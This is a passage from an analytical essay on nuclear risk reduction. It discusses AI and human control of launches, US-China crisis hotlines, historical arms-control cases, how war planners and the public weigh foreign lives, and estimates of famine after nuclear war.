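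Such a promise gives a rival no reason to arm, but it may not change much. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to speak against machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. A promise to leave the final decision to humans also doesn't prevent an AI system from giving a human commander bad information.

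Most nuclear-armed states have resisted stronger language. In November 2025 a UN committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems that demanded human control and oversight. The United Nations lists the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, focuses on American and Russian opposition. Britain and France also voted against the resolution, but China did not. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended their conference.

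Perry World House still considers agreements on AI and nuclear weapons more promising than traditional arms control. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years.

### China's case against guardrails

American officials often say they want "guardrails" for relations with China, such as hotlines and rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, attacked the idea at a press conference in March 2023. He said the phrase amounted to a demand that China "not respond in words or action" to slander or attacks, and that no number of guardrails would prevent a crash if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path (*Foreign Minister Qin Gang Meets the Press*, 2023).

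Chinese scholars make a narrower military argument. American warships and spy planes operate close to China, while Chinese forces seldom operate near the United States. If a telephone call could quickly settle any collision, American commanders might come closer and more often. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* quotes Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese leaders fear that effective hotlines "could actually embolden perceived American military provocations". "Don't come, and then it will be safe," a Chinese analyst said in an interview for International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022).

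Here a government is making the risk compensation argument about its rival. The argument also gives China a reason to preserve some of the danger. The International Crisis Group found that China resists giving American forces too much clarity, to discourage their presence. The Chinese scholar Wang Xue, quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, says that China refuses and delays calls deliberately, to show resolve and exert pressure. An unanswered call then works like one of Schelling's threats that leave something to chance.

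China did not respond when President Clinton tried to make contact after American bombs hit its Belgrade embassy in 1999. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, China waited more than 12 hours to respond. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) adds that China suspended crisis channels during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Yet Chinese and Indian commanders have at least six hotlines along their disputed border, without the 48-hour response window that slows China's other lines. Chinese troops on that border face much the same danger as Indian ones, so China has more to gain from a quick call there.

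American officials reply that the patrols are lawful and that unsafe behaviour by Chinese crews causes the danger. They want to discuss safety at sea without first settling whether American ships should be there. Fortune (2023) reports that Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defence, told senators that the difficulty of reaching China's military in a crisis was "really dangerous".

An episode in autumn 2020 supports the American side. China misread American actions as a possible plan to attack its outposts in the South China Sea, and American officials called through defence channels to explain that no attack was coming, which helped to calm the situation. Neither government was using the false alarm to gain anything, so China gave up no leverage by listening.

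It is hard to tell whether guardrails have made the United States bolder. The United States and China agreed on rules for military encounters in 2014, and American operations later increased, but the International Crisis Group attributes the increase to the Trump administration's wish to challenge Chinese conduct. China cut off military talks in August 2022, but American warships still sailed through the Taiwan Strait later that month. The 2014 rules are also too weak to offer much protection. They are not binding, they leave "safe distance" to the crews' judgment, and they do not apply in territorial waters, whose limits the two countries dispute.

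Rival states can misunderstand each other even when they are talking over a hotline. In one simulation, a Chinese team of experts knew that its side had shot down an American aircraft by accident and assumed that the Americans also knew it was an accident. The American team took the lack of detail in the first call as a sign that the Chinese were hiding something and wondered whether the attack had been deliberate.

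Contacts between the Chinese and US militaries have improved in 2026. Robson (2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying in July that communication was "stronger than it has been in years". According to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Talks on maritime safety followed in Shanghai, where the two sides reviewed how well they had kept to the 2014 rules, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

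China may still object to guardrails. War on the Rocks describes a pattern in which China values negotiating crisis communication channels as diplomacy but doubts that rapid communication is useful in a crisis. China's response to the next collision will be better evidence of its position than the meetings are.

### Steps a state can take alone

James Acton argues in the Belfer Center's *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (2018) that a government can change its own plans even if its rival will not answer a crisis hotline. His concern is *entanglement*, which arises when satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, or when conventional weapons can attack the systems that control nuclear ones.

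If American defences were stopping Russia's conventional missiles in a European war, Russia might attack the satellites that guide those defences. The same satellites warn the United States of nuclear attack, so American leaders might conclude that Russia was about to use nuclear weapons. They might also fear losing their chance to limit the damage from a nuclear war. American strikes on dual-use Chinese or Russian systems could cause similar alarm in China or Russia.

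Acton thought a formal agreement to limit such attacks was unachievable and recommended steps that the United States could take by itself. He proposed that a senior Pentagon official check war plans and new equipment for this danger, and that the government reconsider its reliance on a small number of satellites that do both jobs. Acton and Li (2018) urge China, Russia and the United States to start by making their own officials aware of the problem.

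Rivals cannot exploit some of these steps. China, for example, cannot take advantage of an American decision to leave certain radars off a target list if it does not know about the decision. Separate satellites for nuclear war would be easier to notice. Gentzel points out in a CSIS article that they would weaken deterrence of attacks on conventional satellites, because an enemy would be less afraid of starting a nuclear war by accident. The United States might lose more conventional satellites and still be safer overall, provided the loss did not lead to a wider war.

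### The cuts of 1991

The Latecomer warns that if the United States destroyed all its nuclear weapons overnight, a nuclear war might do less damage, but a global war would probably become more likely. The best-known case of unilateral nuclear restraint was far more modest than total disarmament.

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off round-the-clock alert. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

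Bush gave up weapons that had lost most of their purpose. Many of the short-range missiles in West Germany could have reached little beyond East Germany, which had reunited with West Germany a year earlier. The United States kept its missile submarines, so the cuts gave the Soviet Union no opening to attack.

Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to reciprocate. A failed coup in August had raised doubts about who controlled thousands of weapons spread across republics that were about to become independent, and Bush's offer made it politically easier to bring them back to Russia. A confident, expanding rival might not have reciprocated.

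The two sides did not agree to any inspections, and the United States later complained that Russia had not finished the reductions it had promised. Russia still has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States. The United States did not match an earlier Soviet halt to nuclear testing, which Gorbachev began in August 1985, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

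President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the superpowers signed a convention banning them in 1972. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that secretly developed biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The timing fits Gentzel's claim that Soviet suspicion made the ban backfire.

The motive is less clear. In their 2012 history of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas emphasise the influence of scientists, above all the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov. These scientists persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and they wanted money for a field where the country had fallen behind. The Soviet Union had also been working on biological weapons since the 1920s.

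Soviet officials suspected that the American programme had continued in secret. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff found that American intelligence had encouraged this suspicion by using double agents to pass the Soviet Union false reports of a hidden programme. Nobody has established how much those reports influenced the Soviet decision to expand.

The Soviet Union may also have had motives other than suspicion. The convention had no inspections, so cheating carried little risk, and a secret arsenal would be more valuable once other countries had given theirs up. The case is strong evidence that the ban failed to restrain the Soviet Union, but much weaker evidence that the ban caused an expansion.

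### The delay in the missile talks

In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American intermediate-range missiles in Europe from 1983 to counter the Soviet SS-20. Under the same "two-track" decision, it would meanwhile offer to negotiate reductions on both sides. Gentzel argues that the offer plausibly backfired. Soviet leaders saw a chance that Western peace movements would stop the deployment without any Soviet concession, and the KGB and the East German Stasi spent hundreds of millions trying to turn peace groups against NATO's plan. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was not signed until 1987.

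Historians disagree about how much the Soviet campaign achieved. Gerhard Wettig argues that Moscow strongly influenced the West German peace movement. Holger Nehring and Benjamin Ziemann reply that the movement was largely independent and had its own reasons to oppose the missiles. Soviet leaders may have overestimated their influence, but believing they had it could still have made waiting more attractive.

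The talks also faced obstacles unrelated to the protesters. The Soviet Union first refused to negotiate unless NATO withdrew its decision, and the new Reagan administration did not begin formal talks until November 1981. The following summer the two chief negotiators worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, and both governments rejected it. Soviet negotiators left when the first missiles arrived in November 1983. Three Soviet leaders died between 1982 and 1985, and for a time Gorbachev tied any deal to limits on American missile defence.

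The Soviet Union more than doubled its SS-20 force while NATO's offer stood, so it did respond competitively. But the offer backfired only if it led to a worse outcome than there would have been without it. NATO could have deployed its missiles without offering talks, or not deployed them at all, and neither seems likely to have produced an earlier treaty. The eventual treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

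### Comparing the cases

Historians usually study these measures because something happened, such as a crisis or a broken treaty. A lock that stopped a frightened officer from using a weapon would leave few records, and a launch notice that kept a radar crew calm would probably leave none. This makes failures look more common than they are. But governments tend to adopt measures they expect rivals to tolerate, so the record lacks some of the responses that bolder measures would have provoked. The ratings below cover the evidence about each response, not the value of the measure.

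| Measure | Harm or risk it changed | Visible to the rival? | Response found | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shelters, 1961 | Fallout deaths at home | Yes | None traceable to the shelters | Weak |
| Soviet civil defence, 1970s | Deaths at home, including among leaders | Yes, but analysts disputed its scale | More American attention to leaders as targets; no shelter race | Moderate |
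| 1963 hotline | Misreading in a crisis | Yes | Both sides used it, to reassure and to threaten | Strong on use, weak on boldness |
| Launch notices | False alarms | Yes | Routine cooperation | Strong on use, weak on boldness |
| Locks on weapons | Theft and unauthorised use | Yes, once US officials described them | The Soviet Union later developed its own | Weak on the cause |
| Promises of human control | AI errors in launch decisions | The words are, the systems are not | A matching Chinese statement; few binding commitments sought | Weak so far |
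| US-China guardrails | Accidents near China | Yes | China follows rules selectively and delays calls | Strong on Chinese fears, weak on American boldness |
| US cuts, 1991 | Unauthorised use and early escalation | Mostly | Similar Soviet cuts within eight days | Strong, but the Soviet Union had its own motives |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Biological attack | The treaty was, compliance was not | Secret Soviet expansion | Strong on the expansion, weak on the cause |
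| NATO's offer of talks, 1979 | Attack with little warning | Yes | Propaganda, delay and more SS-20s | Moderate on the response, weak on backfire |

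## How much leaders and publics weigh foreign lives

Gentzel's argument is strongest if the leaders who decide on a war give almost no weight to people outside it. Nobody can observe that weight directly, but war plans, foreign aid, surveys and war games give some indication of it. Much of this evidence concerns enemies or allies, while the argument depends mainly on neutrals. Leaders may hate an enemy's civilians, and they need their allies, so this evidence may be a poor guide to how much weight they give neutrals.

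### The American war plan of 1960

In December 1960 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the country's first comprehensive plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62). According to the National Security Archive, a full attack launched on warning of Soviet preparations would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

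The table combines estimates from two sources, so the rows do not add up to an official total.

| People | Estimated deaths in a full attack |
|---|---|
| Soviet | 108 million, about half the population |
| Chinese | 104 million |
| Polish | 2.6 million |
| West European, from fallout | Up to 100 million, depending on the wind |
| In mostly neutral countries nearby, from fallout | At least 100 million |

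The first three figures come from a June 1961 report by the Joint Chiefs, described in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The last two come from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on war plans at the time and recalled the figures in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*. Ellsberg remembers a total of about 600 million deaths and says that fallout from strikes near Leningrad would have wiped out Finland. The historian William Burr says that nobody has found the document Ellsberg saw, though it may yet turn up in unprocessed Pentagon records (Burr 2023). The figures for neutral countries are therefore much less certain than those for the Soviet Union and China. But the official estimates were probably too low, because they usually counted deaths from blast and not from mass fires.

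US nuclear planners partly treated enemy civilian deaths as a goal, so giving those lives a weight between 0 and 1 does not describe their plans well. According to George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, a study that shaped the SIOP-62 war plan concluded that the United States would have to kill over a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese to "prevail". In 1963 McNamara reported that 533 warheads would be aimed at industry and government in cities, with the intention of destroying 30% of the population. Protecting those civilians, for example with shelters, would therefore give the planners a reason to add weapons.

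### General Shoup's objection

The plan treated China as an enemy whether or not China was fighting. At a briefing, General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked whether the United States could leave China out. General Thomas Power, who ran the planning staff, reportedly hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that "any plan that kills millions of Chinese when it isn't even their war" was not a good one.

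This exchange comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of nuclear strategy. Shoup's written objection, from February 1961, is drier. He argued that the plan broke with a policy, approved by Eisenhower, of attacking China and other communist countries only as necessary. He accepted that the plan had some provision for holding back strikes but thought that provision inadequate.

The next plan, SIOP-63, allowed the president to spare China or any Soviet ally. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) attributes this flexibility to the Kennedy administration's wish for more choices in a war. A president might want to spare China to keep it out of the fighting, so the change doesn't show that anyone had come to value Chinese lives more.

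Many of the other objections were practical. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, warned that so many explosions could make the weapons "a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy". The army wanted to limit fallout on friendly troops and peoples, while the air force saw no need for further limits. Kistiakowsky and Eisenhower were more troubled by the scale of the killing. Eisenhower had said in 1958 that there was a limit to the devastation people could endure, and he later told an aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he let it go ahead.

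### Fallout on neutral countries

The way American planners treated fallout is better evidence of how much they weighed neutral lives, because killing Finns or Indians served no military purpose. The Joint Chiefs set limits on the radiation that American weapons could spread over friendly countries, neutral countries and the Soviet Union's allies. Planners could meet these limits by using smaller bombs or by exploding them higher in the air, which produces less fallout than exploding them on the ground.

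It is unclear whether SIOP-62 met its radiation limits. According to Strategic Air Command's history, it did, because planners had switched many weapons to air bursts. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) cites a declassified history of the earlier plan, according to which the plan's radiation would have exceeded the limits. The accounts may disagree because planners calculated SIOP-62's fallout as if only one weapon would explode at each aiming point, although they often assigned several.

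The planners of SIOP-63, the US nuclear war plan, had to add up the fallout it would cause, and the total exceeded the limits at some of the places they checked. Their count left out fallout from Soviet weapons. They reduced the size of weapons and raised the height of explosions as far as they thought possible, but the plan still exceeded the limits under some conditions. The Joint Chiefs approved it anyway in June 1962, asked the planners to keep trying to reduce the fallout, and had their own staff review the limits.

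The planners gave neutrals some weight, since they changed weapons and tactics partly to protect them, but they were not willing to give up important targets. The same limits also protected allies, whom the United States had strong reasons to spare, so the planners would probably have made some of this effort even if they had cared nothing for neutrals.

This is consistent with a low weight, but we can't calculate a number without knowing how many neutral lives a further change would have saved and what the planners thought they would have to give up to make it. The surviving histories omit many of the details.

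### Civilians in current war plans

American policy has changed a great deal since then. In 2013 the Obama administration announced that all nuclear plans had to follow the law of armed conflict. The most relevant principles of that law are *distinction*, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and *proportionality*, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

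Later administrations kept this commitment. According to the Arms Control Association, the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) repeated it. In 2022 the Pentagon said the country will not intentionally target civilians "in violation of" the law (reproduced in *The United States has published its Nuclear Declaratory Policy*, 2022). That qualification, which was not in the 2013 promise, may leave room for attacks the United States considers legal.

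In *Creeds and Contestation*, Dill and Sagan (2025) conclude from declassified documents and interviews with nine former officials that the law changed the plans. In 1995 a military lawyer at Strategic Command, which plans and commands American nuclear operations, complained that officers there still thought the law did not apply to nuclear weapons. The command then trained nearly all its staff in the law. From 2011 it reviewed its targets with lawyers closely involved, and it narrowed the range of industrial targets as a result.

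But Dill and Sagan found that the United States interprets the law in unusual ways that allow some doubtful targets. They argue that it should stop treating purely political means of control as military targets and stop accepting civilian deaths as a secondary purpose of an attack. They also want better models of the long-term effects of nuclear weapons, and want planners to include those effects when judging proportionality. Including them would matter a great deal for neutral countries, because few of their people would be near an explosion and most of their deaths would come later.

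One of the legal papers in the Nautilus Institute's *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons Laws of Armed Conflict* (2026), written in 2015, applies the protection of civilian infrastructure to nuclear as well as conventional war. This is good evidence that lawyers took the rules seriously, but weaker evidence about how many deaths a president would accept. Planners may follow a rule against targeting civilians and still expect an attack on nearby military sites to kill millions of them.

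Much less is known about Russian and Chinese plans. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, doubts that either country's plans comply with the law. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but for decades its few missiles were accurate enough only for large targets such as cities. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo suggests little concern for civilians, or for neighbouring countries that its radiation might reach. A slide that Russian television showed in 2015, apparently by accident, described the torpedo as a way to contaminate coastal areas with radioactive material and make them unusable for a long time. But both countries have reasons to make their threats sound terrible, so such statements may exaggerate what their leaders would do.

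### What foreign aid implies

Economists have tried to calculate how much the United States values foreigners from what it spends on them. *Why World Redistribution Fails* (Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 2002) starts from the fact that an extra dollar does more good in a poor country than in a rich one. If the United States cared equally about everyone and no aid were wasted, it would send money abroad until an extra dollar did as much good at home as in the poorest countries. It sends far less than that, so either it values foreigners less than Americans or it expects much of the money to be wasted.

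The paper models 118 countries, each of which taxes its own people and redistributes the money as well as it can. For any country that might receive American aid,

(1 − *a*)*b* = *p* × λ(US)/λ(recipient)

Here *a* is the share of aid that is wasted, *b* is the weight on a foreigner's welfare, and *p* is the recipient's price level relative to the American one. Each λ is the benefit of an extra dollar of public money in the corresponding country. The calculation gives only the product on the left, so we cannot tell indifference to foreigners from pessimism about waste.

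Kopczuk and colleagues put the product at 0.16 for the world on average, 0.0035 for India and 0.0005 for Ethiopia. To get the weight itself, we have to assume how much aid is wasted:

| Country | Weight if no aid is wasted | If half is wasted | If 95% is wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| India | 0.0035 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| Ethiopia | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

These weights on welfare are also weights on lives if Indians and Ethiopians lose as much welfare by dying as Americans do. On that assumption, the weights for India and Ethiopia are low enough that, in the crisis model, food reserves for such countries would keep nearly all their benefit.

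The numbers are less precise than they look. France gets a weight of 0.82 mainly because it is rich, so an extra dollar there does only slightly more good than in the United States. The weight doesn't measure how Americans feel about the French. The calculation also depends little on how generous the United States is. Aid to India from all donors came to about $1.60 a person each year, so doubling the American share would hardly have changed the result.

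The results for poor countries also depend heavily on how much the governments in the model dislike inequality. The figure for India rises to 0.0235 if that dislike is weak and falls to 0.0001 if it is strong, while the world average only moves between 0.20 and 0.14. Because the estimate for India can vary by a factor of more than 200, it is not much use for predicting how a president would behave, though even the highest value is small.

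Compassion may explain only part of foreign aid. Kopczuk and colleagues cite research showing that who receives aid depends more on donors' political and strategic interests than on need. In their data, Egypt received about three times as much aid as Ethiopia, although the two had almost the same population and Egypt's income per head was 14 times higher. Countries may also give less because they hope others will pay.

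A bigger problem with applying any of this to war is that governments could give foreign lives much more weight there than their aid spending implies. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to help them. A government that spends little on preventing deaths in Ethiopia may therefore still be very reluctant to cause them, and that reluctance would help restrain it in a crisis.

### Survey experiments on killing civilians

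Surveys can ask about killing directly. In 2015 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino presented a representative sample of Americans with an imaginary war, which they describe in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, but the invasion stalls. The president can press on to Tehran, at the cost of about 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrendering by bombing Mashhad, its second-largest city. Different groups saw different versions of the bombing:

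| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Respondents who preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

About 59% said they would approve of the president's decision to use the nuclear weapon, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million. In another version, the United States could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader stay on as a religious figure without political power. About 40% still preferred the nuclear attack.

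The first two rows imply how much respondents valued a civilian's life relative to an American soldier's. Someone who cared only about the stated deaths would prefer killing 100,000 civilians to losing 20,000 soldiers only if they valued each civilian at less than a fifth of a soldier. With 2 million civilians, the threshold is a hundredth. So a little over half the respondents behaved as if they valued a civilian at less than a fifth of a soldier, and a little under half as if at less than a hundredth.

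Only about 8% of respondents fall between those two thresholds. If people were really weighing lives, making the death toll 20 times larger should have changed more minds. Many respondents probably had a general view about whether such an attack was acceptable and paid little attention to the number. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall 2022) cites a study in which people saw one war as only twice the size of another, although it killed eight times as many people. Respondents may also have assumed that an invasion would kill many Iranians too, which would make the attack look less callous.

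In *Weighing Lives in War* (2020), Sagan and Valentino looked more closely at how Americans trade the lives of foreign civilians against those of their own soldiers, and again found that Americans favour their compatriots. *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, reports experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In all four countries, many people were willing to use nuclear weapons and to kill foreign civilians when this seemed militarily useful.

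Other researchers think the Iran experiment makes people look more ruthless than they are. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the conventional-bombing version for *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They found that most Americans think it is wrong to attack civilians deliberately, and that prompting people to consider the law made them less willing to support the bombing. *Breaking Bad?* (2021), which they wrote with Alexandra Nylen, argues that the design of such experiments can push respondents towards supporting war crimes. The original scenario offers two bad choices and doesn't mention that one is illegal.

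Both results can be right. People may hold a moral rule against killing civilians but fail to apply it unless something reminds them of it. Whether a leader would apply it could then depend on whether advisers mentioned it. A president with a lawyer at hand would hear about the rule, but a dictator with frightened advisers might not.

None of these experiments measures how people value the lives of neutrals. Sagan and Valentino found that support for the attack was linked to a desire for retribution and a willingness to blame Iranian civilians for the war. People have no similar reason to be angry with civilians in a neutral country such as Brazil, so they may give neutrals more weight than enemy civilians, which would be less favourable to Gentzel's argument. A better test would ask respondents whether they support an attack on an enemy missile base that spreads fallout over a neutral country,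 and vary the number of people the fallout kills there.

### Officials in war games

Unlike survey respondents, leaders have to live with the consequences of choosing to bomb a city, and they know more about what could go wrong. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly looked for evidence closer to real decisions in the records of 26 political-military war games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none.

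This contrasts with the public's answers about Iran, but it does not show that officials care more about foreign lives. Pauly considers several possible reasons for restraint. Leaders may fear retaliation, doubt that the weapons would be useful, worry about setting a precedent, want to protect their country's reputation, or think nuclear attacks are wrong. Only the last is directly about the victims, and the other four would restrain even a leader who gave no weight to foreign lives, although a leader who killed many people in neutral countries could expect more damage to the country's reputation.

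Shoup's objection also applies to a choice made in a more recent war game. Sagan describes a secret exercise in the Obama administration in which Russia fired one nuclear missile at a NATO airbase in the Baltic states. One group of officials chose a conventional counterattack on Russian forces. A more senior group preferred to respond with nuclear weapons against military targets in Belarus, a Russian ally that had taken no part in the attack. They may have wanted to avoid hitting Russia itself.

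Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental effects and found that elites and the public generally respond to changes in a scenario in similar ways. Surveys are therefore useful for learning what shifts opinion, even though politicians differ from ordinary people. They are less useful for learning how ready a leader would be to order an attack, because respondents know the war isn't real and have no responsibility for the outcome. A few people would make the real decision, and the average view of thousands of respondents is a poor guide to any one leader's view.

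Public opinion could still influence leaders indirectly. If most voters would approve of killing 100,000 foreign civilians to save American soldiers, a president who refused would lose support. But a fast-moving nuclear crisis leaves leaders little time to gauge public opinion, and a dictator has less need to worry about it.

In 1962 the US air force wanted enough weapons for a disarming first strike on the Soviet Union. McNamara privately advised Kennedy against this because 100 Soviet missiles might survive and kill about 50 million Americans, which he did not consider an "acceptable" level of damage. As Burr describes it, his case rested on American deaths. McNamara may well have been horrified by Soviet deaths too, but the threat to Americans was reason enough to oppose the plan. When a war would be this bad at home, concern for foreigners may add little to a leader's caution, even if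 it is sincere.

### People not yet born

Future generations are bystanders too. Rendall argues that the benefits of nuclear deterrence come early and much of the harm comes late. People alive today benefit if nuclear weapons discourage conventional wars. If deterrence eventually fails, the resulting nuclear war may kill people who had no say in the policy, and it could leave their descendants a poorer world for a very long time.

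If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, a president who serves for eight years has about an 8% chance of facing one, but the chance over a century is about 63%. Rendall thinks the yearly risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million, though expert estimates differ widely and nobody knows. Even at 0.1% a year, the chance would be nearly 10% over a century, compared with less than 1% over eight years.

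People can neglect such a danger without being callous. In two surveys from 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50%, yet they rarely treat nuclear war as the country's most pressing problem. When researchers in the 1980s asked people why they had not chosen it, the most common explanation was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now.

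Gentzel's argument therefore applies to future people as well as to foreigners. Leaders who give little weight to people a century from now have little reason to become bolder if someone preserves seeds and technical knowledge to help those people recover from a war. But a measure that makes war less likely every year also protects people alive today, and leaders could respond to that part of its benefit. They are also likely to underinvest in such a measure, because most of the people it would save are not yet alive.

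### How low and how stable the weight seems

The weight given to the lives of neutrals in poor countries seems more likely to be below 0.1 than above it. American planners adjusted their weapons to reduce fallout but approved a plan that exceeded their own limits, and the United States spends very little on saving lives in poor countries. The evidence is mostly American, and much of it is 60 years old. It does not support a precise figure such as 0.01. A moral objection to killing could also make the true weight much higher than an estimate based on foreign aid.

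Leaders probably give much more weight to the lives of allies, whom they need, though the early war plans still put many of them in danger. It is harder to say how much weight enemy civilians get, because an angry public may be willing to kill them in large numbers, while military lawyers now try to limit the harm to them.

How much foreign lives count also depends on whether leaders or planners are weighing them. Presidents Nixon, Carter and Reagan all asked for less destructive nuclear options, but Burr finds that the options still required large numbers of weapons into the 1980s. A president who cared about foreigners might therefore have been more cautious about starting a war, but would have had only very destructive plans to choose from once it began. The president's concern for foreign lives is what matters for risk compensation in a crisis, but the planners' concern may matter more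 for decisions about how many weapons to build.

Leaders' values and their views of which countries are neutral are both likely to change. A new leader can bring different values, and fear or anger can change the values of an existing one. A leader can also stop seeing a country as neutral even though it hasn't entered the war, as happened with China in SIOP-62 and Belarus in the Obama administration's war game. A rival could see food reserves in such a country as help for the enemy. Reserves are less likely to provoke a response if they are in countries that no nuclear-armed state expects to fight and that have no close military ties to one.

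## Famine after nuclear war and whether preparing for it emboldens leaders

A country unlikely to be attacked in a nuclear war could still lose most of its food, because smoke from burning cities could dim the sun worldwide. If the more pessimistic researchers are right about the smoke, famine would kill many times more people than the explosions.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat from a nuclear explosion over a city starts fires, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If enough material burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air carries soot high into the sky. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, where no rain falls to remove it, can stay for years. Sunlight heats the black particles there, which lifts them higher and helps them spread around the globe. The ground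 below gets less light, warmth and rain, so crops fail.

Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 showed that sunlight can lift smoke high into the stratosphere. The fires in each country produced at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot. A nuclear war would have to send up hundreds of times more to cause a famine.

In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues estimated how six possible nuclear wars would affect food supplies. Five were between India and Pakistan, and the sixth was between Russia and the United States with its allies. They fed the cooling projected by a climate model into models of crops and ocean fishing, then calculated how many people each country could feed from its own production.

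| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
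| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column shows the number of people who would get no food if everyone else got just enough to survive. The estimates assume that countries stop trading food, that people finish all stored food in the first year, and that they eat half the grain normally fed to animals. In the largest war, farming regions would cool by up to 15°C and harvests would fall by about 90%. In the smallest, the cooling would peak at 1.5°C and harvests would fall by 7%, which would still be a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961.

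Most of the people who starved would live in countries that were not attacked. The largest scenario assumes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain, which together had about 2.1 billion people in 2010, the year of Xia's population figures. Even if everyone in those countries starved, more than 3 billion of the 5.3 billion people without food would live elsewhere.

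Cooling after a nuclear war would cut harvests far more in cold countries than in warm ones. In the worst war between India and Pakistan, if farmers kept feeding their animals as usual, the food available in those two countries would fall by about a fifth. It would fall by 86% in the United States and 91% in Russia, though neither had fought in the war. In a war between the United States and Russia, each would lose about 99% of its food, so the famine would also strike the people whose leaders had started the war.

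Much of the food shortage in the smaller wars would come from the halt in trade. Even without a war, stopping trade would leave about 5% of the world's people, roughly 350 million, without enough food. If countries shared food equally, there would be enough for everyone in the smallest war. There would also be enough in the worst war between India and Pakistan, provided people ate all the grain grown for animals and wasted nothing. The largest war is the only one in which sharing could not make up for the lost food.

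### The dispute over soot

Researchers disagree more about the fires than about the climate. Scientists at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from the war with 100 small weapons in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018). The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual figure of 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where the weather soon removed it. The cooling was slight, was mainly in the far north and faded within five years. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 km, they got much the same cooling as earlier researchers.

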